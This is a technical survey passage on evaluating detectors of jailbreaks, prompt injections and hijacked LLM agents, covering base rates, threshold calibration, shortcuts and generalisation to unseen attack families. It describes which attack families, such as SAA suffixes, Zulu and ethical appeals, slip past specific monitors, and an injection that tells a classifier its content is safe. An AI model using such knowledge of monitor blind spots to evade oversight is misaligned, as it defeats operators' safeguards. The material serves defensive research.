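Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only to 9%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to defences against deception and gets almost the same precision, 47.6%, when 1% of interactions are attacks and the FPR is 1%. So if attacks are ten times rarer, the FPR has to be about ten times lower to keep the same precision. Operators rarely know how common attacks are, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates.

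Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate needs to be.

Most test sets contain far too many attacks to reveal the problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in tool-use records. In the test sets that mixed attacks and normal behaviour, between 16% and 86% of the examples were attacks or anomalies. They also trained a logistic regression, similar in form to a combiner, on tool counts and ten measurements of behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.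 Changing only the share of hard benign examples moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

A detector with a much better AUROC can still have low precision when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a text classifier that detected prompt injections with an AUROC of 0.998. Its precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack, but would fall to 7% if only one in a thousand were.

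An operator can tolerate low precision if an alarm only sends the prompt to a second check that uses more compute, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. But if an alarm blocks the user, 999 false alarms for every 90 attacks stopped is probably too many.

### From data to a score, and from a score to a decision

Data affect a detector's decision in two steps. The reference data, which for a supervised combiner are its labelled training examples, shape the score each prompt gets. The calibration data then determine the threshold.

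To aim for an FPR of α, a developer can score *n* benign calibration prompts, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use one of them as the threshold:

$$\tau_\alpha=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Here $s_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th lowest score, and the brackets around the product mean rounding up. With 200 prompts and a target of 5%, *k* is 191, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. This step needs no attack prompts. It keeps the FPR at or below 5% on average if the calibration prompts and the real traffic come from the same distribution and the detector did not learn from the calibration prompts.

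When the target is low, the true false positive rate (FPR) can vary a lot around its average. With 200 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score, and one unusual prompt can move it a long way. Nine times out of ten, the true FPR will be between about 0.2% and 2.4%. With 2,000 prompts, the range is about 0.7% to 1.4%.

An any-signal rule flags a prompt when any signal crosses its own threshold, so false positives from different signals can add up. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) set the threshold for each of three signals at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), and the combined FPR was about 14%. Dividing the 5% target by the number of signals, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the combined FPR within 5%, but it makes each threshold stricter than necessary if the signals tend to raise false alarms on the same prompts. A learned combiner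 avoids the problem because it produces one score with one threshold.

A developer can also set the threshold from attacks instead of benign prompts. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. This fixes the TPR on familiar attacks but doesn't limit the FPR. Their precision figures imply that the logistic regression's FPR was about a quarter of its TPR, so if it still caught 80% of attacks in the test data, it flagged about 20% of normal behaviour.

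### Choosing a threshold with the F-beta score

Another option is to put a price on each kind of mistake and choose the threshold with the best result on validation data. The F-beta score, of which F2 is one case, does this:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2FN+FP}$$

*P* is precision and *R* is recall, another name for the TPR. The counts *TP*, *FN* and *FP* are the same as in the F2 formula. A missed attack counts β² times as much as a false alarm. Alon and Kamfonas use a β of 2, and AlignTree uses 0.2.

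Alon and Kamfonas say that the choice of β should depend on how harmful it is to refuse legitimate questions compared with releasing forbidden answers, on the expected mix of prompts, and on the protected model's own defences. If the model already refuses most jailbreaks, a smaller β makes sense.

The drawback is that the best threshold depends on how common attacks are in the validation data. Take two invented thresholds for the same detector:

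| Threshold | TPR | FPR | F2 if half of prompts are attacks | F2 if one in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Higher | 70% | 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.61 |

A developer with a balanced validation set would choose the lower threshold, although the higher one is much better by the same metric in real traffic. The developer can avoid this by measuring the TPR and FPR on the validation data and calculating the F-beta score for the attack rate expected in use. Just over 1% of Alon and Kamfonas's validation prompts were attacks, which is far more realistic than half but may still be too many.

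The F-beta score can also be nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times with different random seeds and chose each threshold by its F1 score, which weights the two mistakes equally. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but test performance hardly changed. When most validation prompts score close to 0 or 1, they are little help in choosing a threshold for the harder prompts in between.

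### Thresholds set on the wrong benign prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds chosen on curated prompts work on real users' prompts. They tested windowed perplexity and four detectors that use the protected model's internals. The four are the linear probe trained without jailbreaks, HiddenDetect, MTK and GradSafe. MTK compares each prompt with stored benign and malicious prompts, while GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe reference prompts.

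Only the probe is a supervised classifier in the usual sense, and none of the five combines named signals. The curated prompts came from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and the real ones came from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations.

MTK performed about as well as originally reported on prompts like those in the original test. Zhang and colleagues had reported a TPR of 95% on Llama-2 at an FPR of 5%. With a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues caught 92.9% of GCG attacks on the same model, and the FPR on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, however, the FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the protected model. At the highest rate, a service with a million benign prompts a day could get 272,000 false alarms instead of the expected 50,000.

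The other detectors had similar problems. At a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, GradSafe flagged 7.8% to 30.4% of benign ToxicChat prompts, and windowed perplexity flagged 12.2% to 17.4%. HiddenDetect did better, flagging 2.6% to 9.8%. On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations.

Some deviation from 5% is normal with only 200 calibration prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%. They also ruled out two explanations. Calibrating on equally small samples from ToxicChat still gave MTK a lower FPR than calibrating on Dolly, and removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

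MTK and the probe flag too many prompts from other sources for an additional reason. Both also used Dolly prompts as benign reference data, so they gave other Dolly prompts particularly low scores, and calibrating on those scores produced a low threshold. A developer can make the same mistake with a supervised combiner by training and calibrating it on prompts from the same benign collection. Even if the two sets share no prompts, the threshold will be too low for real traffic.

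Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brings the FPR back to about 5%, but fewer attacks then exceed it. The table shows the linear probe's results, with the share of attacks caught averaged over twelve families.

| Protected model | FPR on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
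| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The last two columns use the same probe and scores, so the whole difference between them comes from the threshold. Much of the detection rate a developer would have reported with the Dolly threshold came from false alarms the developer had not measured.

Tehabsim and colleagues say ToxicChat and WildChat are useful stand-ins for real traffic but don't represent every deployment. WildChat's benign labels also come from an automatic procedure, though most may be right. A developer should therefore calibrate on the product's own traffic where possible. For example, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* sets a perplexity threshold on benign emails for an attack that arrives by email.

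### Adding benign prompts to the training data

A developer can try to reduce false alarms without raising the threshold by adding harmless prompts like those that cause them to the training data, so that such prompts score lower. Shire and Kim tested this on text classifiers for prompt injection. They wrote 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language, added them to the training set and retrained the classifiers. They measured the FPR on two groups of harmless prompts about similar subjects, one written for the benchmark and the other taken from public collections.

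| Text classifier | FPR on written prompts, before → after | FPR on collected prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The added prompts almost eliminated false alarms on the written group, whose style they shared, but barely reduced them on the collected group. Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of all 419 made no clear difference to the collected group. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts from the public collections, which might have worked better.

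Raising the threshold would not have been enough. Before the retraining, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless prompts in the two groups a score of at least 0.9. No threshold kept the FPR on the collected group at 10% or less and F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more. These prompts were selected to be difficult, so the rates do not predict the FPR on ordinary traffic. A combiner that uses such a classifier as one of its signals would receive the same high scores and would need another signal to identify the prompts as harmless.

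### A high AUROC with few attacks caught

With thresholds set on real users' prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues compared the detectors' rankings with the share of attacks they caught. The results for Llama-3 are averages over twelve attack families:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at a target FPR of 5% | TPR at a target FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
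| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the best AUROC, but at the stricter 1% threshold it catches less than half as many attacks as the probe. The probe catches 41.6% on average, the highest rate at that threshold for any internal detector on any of the four models. Windowed perplexity looks almost useless by AUROC, but it catches nearly as many attacks as MTK at 1% because it detects a few attack families very well and the rest poorly.

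The figures at 1% are rough because Tehabsim and colleagues measured FPRs on 500 prompts, where 1% is five prompts. The families range from 19 to 500 prompts, but each counts equally in the average. Some results also depend on how Tehabsim and colleagues adapted HiddenDetect and, for every model except Llama-2, GradSafe. The table is therefore not a general ranking of the detectors.

Averages also hide large differences between attack families. The next table shows MTK's TPR for some of the larger families at a target FPR of 5%. DrAttack breaks a harmful request into parts and has the model put it back together.

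| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |

The same method, with the same kind of reference data, misses SAA on Llama-3 and AutoDAN on Mistral, even though its AUROC is 0.918 in the first case and 0.925 in the second. An extreme example shows how. Suppose that every attack in a family gets the same score, and 6% of benign prompts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.94. But a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts is above the attacks' score and catches none of them, while one that flags 7% catches them all.

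For SAA on Llama-2, MTK's TPR jumps from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%.

The SAA attacks in the main test all use one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also attached SAA suffixes to 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so MTK could recognise the harmful requests on these two models, but the suffixes hid them. On Vicuna, removing the suffixes raised detection only from 1.8% to 6.7%. Tehabsim and colleagues did not re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, so these attacks may be weaker than fresh ones.

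Such gaps occur in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, where at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at the 5% target. Without SAA, nine combinations still have such a gap, and eight of those involve Zulu. These published attacks were not designed to evade the detectors, so an attacker who knew the detector could probably evade it more often.

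A low TPR can also mean that the detector ranks the attacks badly, in which case a slightly lower threshold won't help. The linear probe's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 is 0.586, close to chance. The probe learned to separate plain harmful requests from benign prompts, and SAA prompts apparently don't resemble either enough for it to rank them well. Windowed perplexity has an AUROC of 1.000 on the same prompts.

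In the published figures for Llama-3 at the 1% target, an any-signal rule using both the probe and perplexity would raise average detection over the twelve families from 41.6% to at least about 50%, because perplexity catches all the SAA prompts that the probe misses. The two thresholds have measured FPRs of 0.4% and 1.0%, so the rule would flag at most 1.4% of benign prompts. A supervised combiner could do better still, but only if perplexity helped separate attacks from benign prompts in its training data.

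HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 is 0.090, so SAA prompts usually score lower than benign ones. A combiner trained without such attacks would treat this low score as evidence that the prompt is harmless. One trained with them could learn that a low HiddenDetect score together with high perplexity suggests an attack.

### Replacing some of the reference prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much MTK's reference data matter by running it with 50 random seeds, which changed the stored prompts, the test sample and other random choices. Average AUROC varied little, but SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. That range was the same when they changed only the stored prompts. The seed in the released configuration ranked first of the 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. They draw no conclusion about why it ranked so high, but a developer who builds MTK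 with another random selection should expect somewhat worse results.

Random selections differ in many ways, so Tehabsim and colleagues then made a controlled change. MTK's malicious reference prompts include 600 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They replaced 200 of these with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each time, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold for an FPR of 5%. Each cell gives the TPR on SAA, then the average TPR for the other eleven families, over three sets of reference prompts.

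| Reference prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the SAA-like prompts raised SAA detection from almost nothing to 100%, while the average for the other families fell by about six percentage points. Results on Vicuna were much the same. On Llama-2, SAA detection also rose sharply, and detection of the other families fell no more than with ordinary replacements. On Mistral, the SAA-like prompts lowered SAA detection and reduced the average for the other families to 9.5%. Ordinary replacements also did some harm there, but far less.

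Shuffling the SAA-like strings or replacing them with random ones also brought SAA detection to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so on these models the exact suffix seems to matter less than having some garbled text in the reference prompts. On Mistral, using random strings reduced SAA detection to zero.

The value of the exchange depends on how common SAA is among the attacks a service receives. On Llama-3, the gain of 99.8 points on SAA outweighs the loss of 5.8 points on the others if SAA makes up more than about 5.5% of attacks, assuming the other eleven are equally common. On Vicuna, the break-even share is about 6.7%. On Mistral, the change makes detection worse whatever the mix.

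A few malformed reference prompts can also affect detection. Three of the malicious prompts for Llama-2 were formatting errors in the source data, and MTK often placed them close to SAA attacks. Across the 50 seeds, sets with more of these errors tended to have a higher AUROC for SAA, and replacing them with ordinary prompts lowered it. The errors contributed little to the low TPR at 5%, and Tehabsim and colleagues showed the effect only on Llama-2.

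### What carries over to supervised combiners

MTK's final stage learns only from benign prompts and flags unusual ones, whereas a supervised combiner also learns from labelled attacks. Adding a malicious reference prompt therefore changes MTK's measurements without giving the final stage a labelled example of what to flag. This may be why SAA-like prompts could make SAA detection worse on Mistral. Labelled SAA attacks would normally raise a supervised combiner's scores for similar prompts, if its signals distinguish them from benign ones. The sizes of the changes would probably also differ between MTK and a supervised combiner.

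The competition between attack families does carry over, because it follows from the fixed false-alarm budget. A combiner approximates the likelihood ratio for the mixture of attacks in its training set. If family *k* makes up a share $c_k$ of those attacks, and $\Lambda_k$ is the ratio for that family alone, then

$$\Lambda(s)=\sum_k c_k\,\Lambda_k(s)$$

Adding examples of one attack family raises its share and lowers the others'. The invented example below divides prompts into three groups, and the last two columns give the likelihood ratios for two training sets.

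| Kind of prompt | Benign prompts | Suffix attacks | Role-play attacks | Ratio, 80% suffix attacks in training | Ratio, 20% suffix attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 3% | 90% | 0% | 24 | 6 |
| Fluent text, high guard-model score | 3% | 10% | 80% | 8 | 22 |
| Everything else | 94% | 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

With an FPR budget of 3%, the operator can flag only one of the first two groups. The combiner trained mostly on suffix attacks flags garbled text, catching 90% of suffix attacks and no role-play attacks. The one trained mostly on role-play attacks flags the second group, catching 80% of role-play attacks but only 10% of suffix attacks. With a budget of 6%, both combiners flag both groups, so they catch the same attacks. The mix of attacks in the training set therefore matters most when the FPR budget is small.

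The number of training examples in each attack family often reflects how easy they were to produce. Alon and Kamfonas had about 18 times as many program-generated suffix attacks as hand-written jailbreaks, but that ratio doesn't measure how often users send each kind. A developer can correct this without collecting more data by weighting each example in the loss so that a family's total weight matches its expected frequency or the harm it could do.

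Reweighting can raise the TPR for one attack family while lowering it for another, and an overall average may hide the drop. In MTK's results on Llama-3, the average over all twelve families rose from 72% to 75% with the SAA-like prompts, although detection of the other eleven fell. After any change to the training data, a developer should therefore set the threshold again on real traffic and compare the TPR family by family.

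## Why learned combiners miss attack families absent from training

A supervised combiner can miss a new attack family for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A developer with some examples of the new family can usually work out which reason applies, although several can apply at once.

| Cause | What tests on the new family show | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| No signal responds to the family | Every signal takes the same values as on benign prompts | A new signal |
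| A signal responds but has too little weight | One signal alone detects the family better than the combiner does | Refitting with examples of the family |
| The combiner relies on a shortcut | Detection depends on the source or format of the prompts, even for the same attack | Training data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label |
| Scores rise but stay below the threshold | AUROC is high and the TPR is low | A larger FPR budget, or a signal that separates the family more sharply |

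### No signal responds

If the signals have the same distribution on a new attack family as on benign prompts, any combining rule will flag the same share of attacks as of benign prompts, however good its training data. Alon and Kamfonas's combiner missed every hand-written jailbreak in its test set for essentially this reason, even though its training data included some hand-written jailbreaks.

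Adding signals helps a combiner catch an attack only if at least one of the new signals responds to that attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven safeguards stacked around a language model, without a learned combiner. On a shared set of adversarial prompts, four of the seven almost always let the model's own answer through. A combiner built from seven such safeguards would have at most three useful signals against those attacks.

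### A signal responds but has too little weight

The earlier two-signal example shows how a combiner can fail even when one of its signals detects the new attacks well. Signal A is high perplexity, and signal B is a guard model's flag. Suppose the combiner learned only from suffix attacks, and users then start sending role-play attacks. Signal A fires on 5% of these, no more often than on benign prompts, but signal B fires on 80%. As before, the two signals are independent within each group.

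| Signals that fire | Suffix attacks | Role-play attacks | Benign prompts | Likelihood ratio, suffix attacks only | Likelihood ratio, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 4% | 0.1% | 450 | 245 |
| A only | 45% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| B only | 5% | 76% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 21 |
| Neither | 5% | 19% | 93.1% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

With an FPR limit of 5%, the rule learned from suffix attacks flags every prompt on which A fires. It catches 5% of role-play attacks, no better than flagging 5% of prompts at random. B alone would have caught 80% of role-play attacks at an FPR of 2%. The hand-written rule that flags a prompt if either signal fires catches 81%, but its FPR of 6.9% exceeds the limit.

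If the developer retrains the combiner on equal numbers of suffix and role-play attacks, "B only" moves above "A only" in the ranking. The operator now flags every prompt on which B fires, because also flagging "A only" prompts would again raise the FPR to 6.9%. The new rule catches 80% of role-play attacks, but only 50% of suffix attacks, down from 90%.

Part of that loss comes from using yes-or-no signals, which leave the new rule's FPR three percentage points below the allowed maximum. Flagging a random selection of the "A only" prompts until the FPR reached that maximum would bring detection of suffix attacks back to about 78%, and a combiner that received raw perplexity scores could do better.

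The two middle rows swap places when role-play attacks make up about 14% of the training attacks. At 10%, the combiner would still flag exactly the prompts on which A fires, so adding that many role-play attacks to the training data would bring no improvement at this budget.

### Scores that stay below the threshold

In the example, the combiner trained on suffix attacks ranks most role-play attacks above most benign prompts, with an AUROC of 0.85, but it catches only 5% of them. Retraining on the equal mix raises the AUROC only to 0.89, while the TPR rises from 5% to 80%. A developer who looked only at AUROC would hardly notice the failure or the improvement from retraining.

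Here the scores stay below the threshold because B has too little weight, so retraining fixes both problems. But sometimes the weights are already as good as they can be. For example, a guard model might score a new attack family above nearly all benign prompts but below the chemistry questions that set the threshold. The operator then has to accept more false alarms or find another signal.

Tehabsim and colleagues call a high AUROC with a low TPR an operating-point failure. They contrast it with a ranking failure, in which attacks don't score clearly above benign prompts, as with their linear probe and SAA on Llama-3.

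### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data only because of how the data were collected. Suppose that most of the training attacks come from a contest about hijacking email assistants, so that 95% of the attacks begin with "Subject:", compared with 5% of the benign prompts. If this header became a third signal in the example, independent of A and B within each class, logistic regression would give it a weight of

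$$\ln\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.05/0.95}=\ln 361\approx 5.9$$

This combiner would look excellent on the contest data, but it gives high perplexity a weight of only 5.1. When an attack on which A alone fires lacks the header, its likelihood ratio drops from 9.2 to 0.48. The ratio for a harmless email on which neither A nor B fires rises from 0.05 to 1.02, so the combiner now ranks the email above the attack.

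Prompt length or a probe's score can unintentionally give a learned combiner a shortcut. If every benign training example is a short question and every attack is a long story, the combiner can separate them by length alone.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example of a text classifier reacting to the surface wording of a prompt. The author took a set of prompt injections and added text to each telling the classifier that the content was safe and to answer "No". Prompt-Guard-2, a small text classifier, missed 55.7% of the original attacks but only 4.3% of the new versions. The added text was full of commands, which made each prompt look more like a typical injection. The same reliance on wording makes the classifier miss injections phrased like ordinary text.

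### Tests that leave out whole datasets

Fomin measured how much ordinary tests overestimate detectors' performance on data from new sources. The detectors were linear probes rather than combiners of a few named signals, and the attacks included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, examples from every dataset appear in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe trains on all datasets except one and classifies the prompts in that one. Fomin held out each of the 17 datasets in the pooled collection in turn.

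| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Llama's AUROC of 0.996 means that a random benign prompt outscores a random attack about once in 250 comparisons. At 0.912, this happens about once in 11. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the second figure pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy was also 1 to 25 percentage points lower on each of the six datasets that come with their own test sets when the probe had not trained on that dataset.

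One of these datasets contains only benign emails from Enron, an energy company. The probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test set when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on none. It may have learned a shortcut like the invented "Subject:" header. Without the Enron emails, most emails in the training data contain injected instructions, so a probe could learn that emails are usually attacks.

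Detection of left-out attacks also varied widely across datasets and models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 43% of HarmBench's. It caught 99% of the prompts in InjecAgent, where the malicious instruction is hidden in a tool's output, but the corresponding probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. A good result on one left-out dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will do on another dataset, or on the same dataset with another model.

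### How many of the learned features are shortcuts?

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. Fomin fitted a classifier to these features and calculated how much of each weight remained when a dataset was left out:

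$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature *j* when training includes all datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when training leaves out dataset *i*. If leaving out one dataset lowers a weight from 2 to 0.06, the feature's retention is 3%. Fomin found a feature with this retention, even though it was much more common in attacks than in benign prompts.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. By that definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of the 50 for Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and other cut-offs gave shares from 14% to 56%.

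However, a feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Six of the shortcuts come from Mosscap, the only dataset devoted to password extraction. All of its prompts share one system prompt, and a feature that detects this system prompt would be a shortcut. But a feature that correctly detects attempts to extract a password would also lose its weight without Mosscap, so the retention measure cannot distinguish between the two.

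Removing the 14 features from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test.

Other experiments suggest why the gap is hard to close. A classifier could tell from Llama's activations which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy, so the activations give the probe plenty of information about the source. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets, which should have made the probe rely on the attack if source and attack were represented separately. But average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Detection of injected emails from LLMail-Inject rose by 21 points, while detection of InjecAgent fell by 34. The directions that identify the datasets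 apparently also help to identify some attacks.

That was one of seven remedies Fomin tried. Others gave more weight to small datasets, balanced the attack categories, or trained a network to make its internal features uninformative about the source. The best one removed the shortcut features for Gemma, which improved accuracy by 0.7 points. None of the standard methods nearly closed the gap, but Fomin did not tune every method exhaustively, so a better version of one might work.

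### Tests that leave out types of jailbreak

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* reports a much smaller drop. The detector was BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned as a text classifier. On random splits, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average. The researchers then left out one type of jailbreak at a time.

| Type left out of training | What the prompt does | Attacks caught |
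|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Asks the model to play a character | 96% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on an unrestricted mode | 100% |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Asks the model to behave as if it were jailbroken | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral argument for breaking the rules | 92% |

The superior-model, sudo-mode and simulated-jailbreak prompts all claim some special status that frees the model from its rules. When the researchers left out one of these types, the other two stayed in the training data, and the researchers credit them for the near-perfect detection. Ethical appeals had no such similar type in the training data. When they were left out, the share missed rose from 1.7% on random splits to 8%. The AUROC was still 0.99, so at least some of these misses came from the threshold rather than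 from poor ranking.

Even the result for ethical appeals may be optimistic. The researchers labelled some of the jailbreaks by type themselves and labelled the rest with other classifiers that were just over 80% accurate. Some prompts of the left-out type could therefore have remained in the training data under another label. The labelled examples also included only ten ethical appeals.

The jailbreaks also share vocabulary across types. "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "DAN" were among the most common keywords, and a classifier that has learned them can recognise a new strategy written in the same style. These keywords wouldn't help it detect a garbled suffix or a request in Zulu, and the study excluded random strings and languages other than English. The study is therefore better evidence about new variations on hand-written English jailbreaks than about new families in general.

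AdvGuard, a trained classifier that detects attempts to make an application reveal its system prompt, did even better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested it with each of four attack families left out of training in turn. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, so a detector can recognise that goal even when the method is new. Attackers can use jailbreaks to request anything from malware to poison recipes, so a jailbreak detector has fewer shared features to rely on.

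### An earlier test with much worse results

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that activation probes transferred badly to new attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, ran the prompts on five open models, and used an automated judge to mark which attacks succeeded. They then trained the probes to predict success from the activations at the end of each prompt.

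Kirch and colleagues' probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models, and at least 70% accurate for the other two, on attack methods seen in training. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the left-out method was typically below 70%, and individual results were often below the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was Mistral, which had no safety fine-tuning. Nonlinear probes had the same problem as linear ones.

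Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. This is plausible, but the way the labels were assigned could also explain part of the result. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Qwen, for example, the median was 10% and the highest was over 60%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by recognising the method, but this would be useless or misleading for a method it had not trained on.

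The study also provides only indirect evidence about detection. Every prompt in it was an attack, so the probes learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones, not attacks from benign prompts. A detector might still catch two jailbreaks that succeed for different reasons if both contain an obviously harmful request.

### Does similarity to known attacks help?

The ethical appeals suggest that an attack is harder to detect the less it resembles those in training. But an attack that closely resembles known ones is harder to recognise as new. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second task, using the activations of four models on eleven kinds of attack and leaving one kind out in each of 330 test configurations. Its methods monitor a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm when none of the known kinds explains it.

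With thresholds that allowed few false alarms on known attacks, one method recognised 46% of the streams that switched to a new kind of attack. Another, which accumulates evidence over a longer period, recognised 65%. Most of the missed attacks were close to a known kind, and across the eleven kinds, detection correlated at 0.98 with distance from the nearest known kind.

If attacks that resemble known ones are also easier to catch, as the results for ethical appeals suggest, the two kinds of detector would complement each other. The ordinary detector may still flag attacks too familiar to register as new, and attacks different enough to evade it may stand out as new. Qian and colleagues found that adding either of their methods to an existing detector stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would have succeeded.

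### A new dataset is not the same as a new attack family

Leaving a dataset out of training tests whether a detector works on prompts from a new source. Those prompts may differ from the training prompts in subject, format, length and labelling rules, but they can still contain kinds of attack the detector was trained on. For example, if three datasets contain GCG prompts and the developer leaves one out, the detector still trains on GCG prompts from the other two.

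Leaving an attack family out of training tests whether the detector works on a new attack method, but the test data can otherwise closely resemble the training data. If the developer applies ten methods to the same harmful requests and leaves out one method, the detector has already trained on the requests in the test. The benign test prompts also usually come from the same sources as those in training. In an extreme case, a detector could learn what one benign collection looks like and flag everything else. It would catch every new attack family in the test with no false alarms, but it would flag most real users in deployment.

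AdvGuard split one pool of benign prompts into training, validation and test sets, so its lack of false alarms shows little about benign prompts from other sources. Fomin's test addresses this risk by keeping its benign source, the Enron emails, out of training.

Fomin also tried leaving out whole categories. For plain harmful requests, accuracy dropped from 71% to 45%. That category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, which are similar enough that training a probe on one makes it better at detecting the other. For jailbreaks, accuracy dropped only from 71% to 70%. Leaving out that category removed two datasets, but at least two others, which Fomin classed as mixed, also include jailbreaks and stayed in the training data. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe can detect jailbreaks without having trained on any.

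The most demanding test leaves out of training both the attack family, wherever it occurs, and the sources of the benign test prompts. If the detector fails, the developer can put back one of these at a time to see which omission caused the failure. An operator launching a product for a new group of users should care most about new benign sources, but one who expects new attack programs and already has good data on its users should care more about left-out families.

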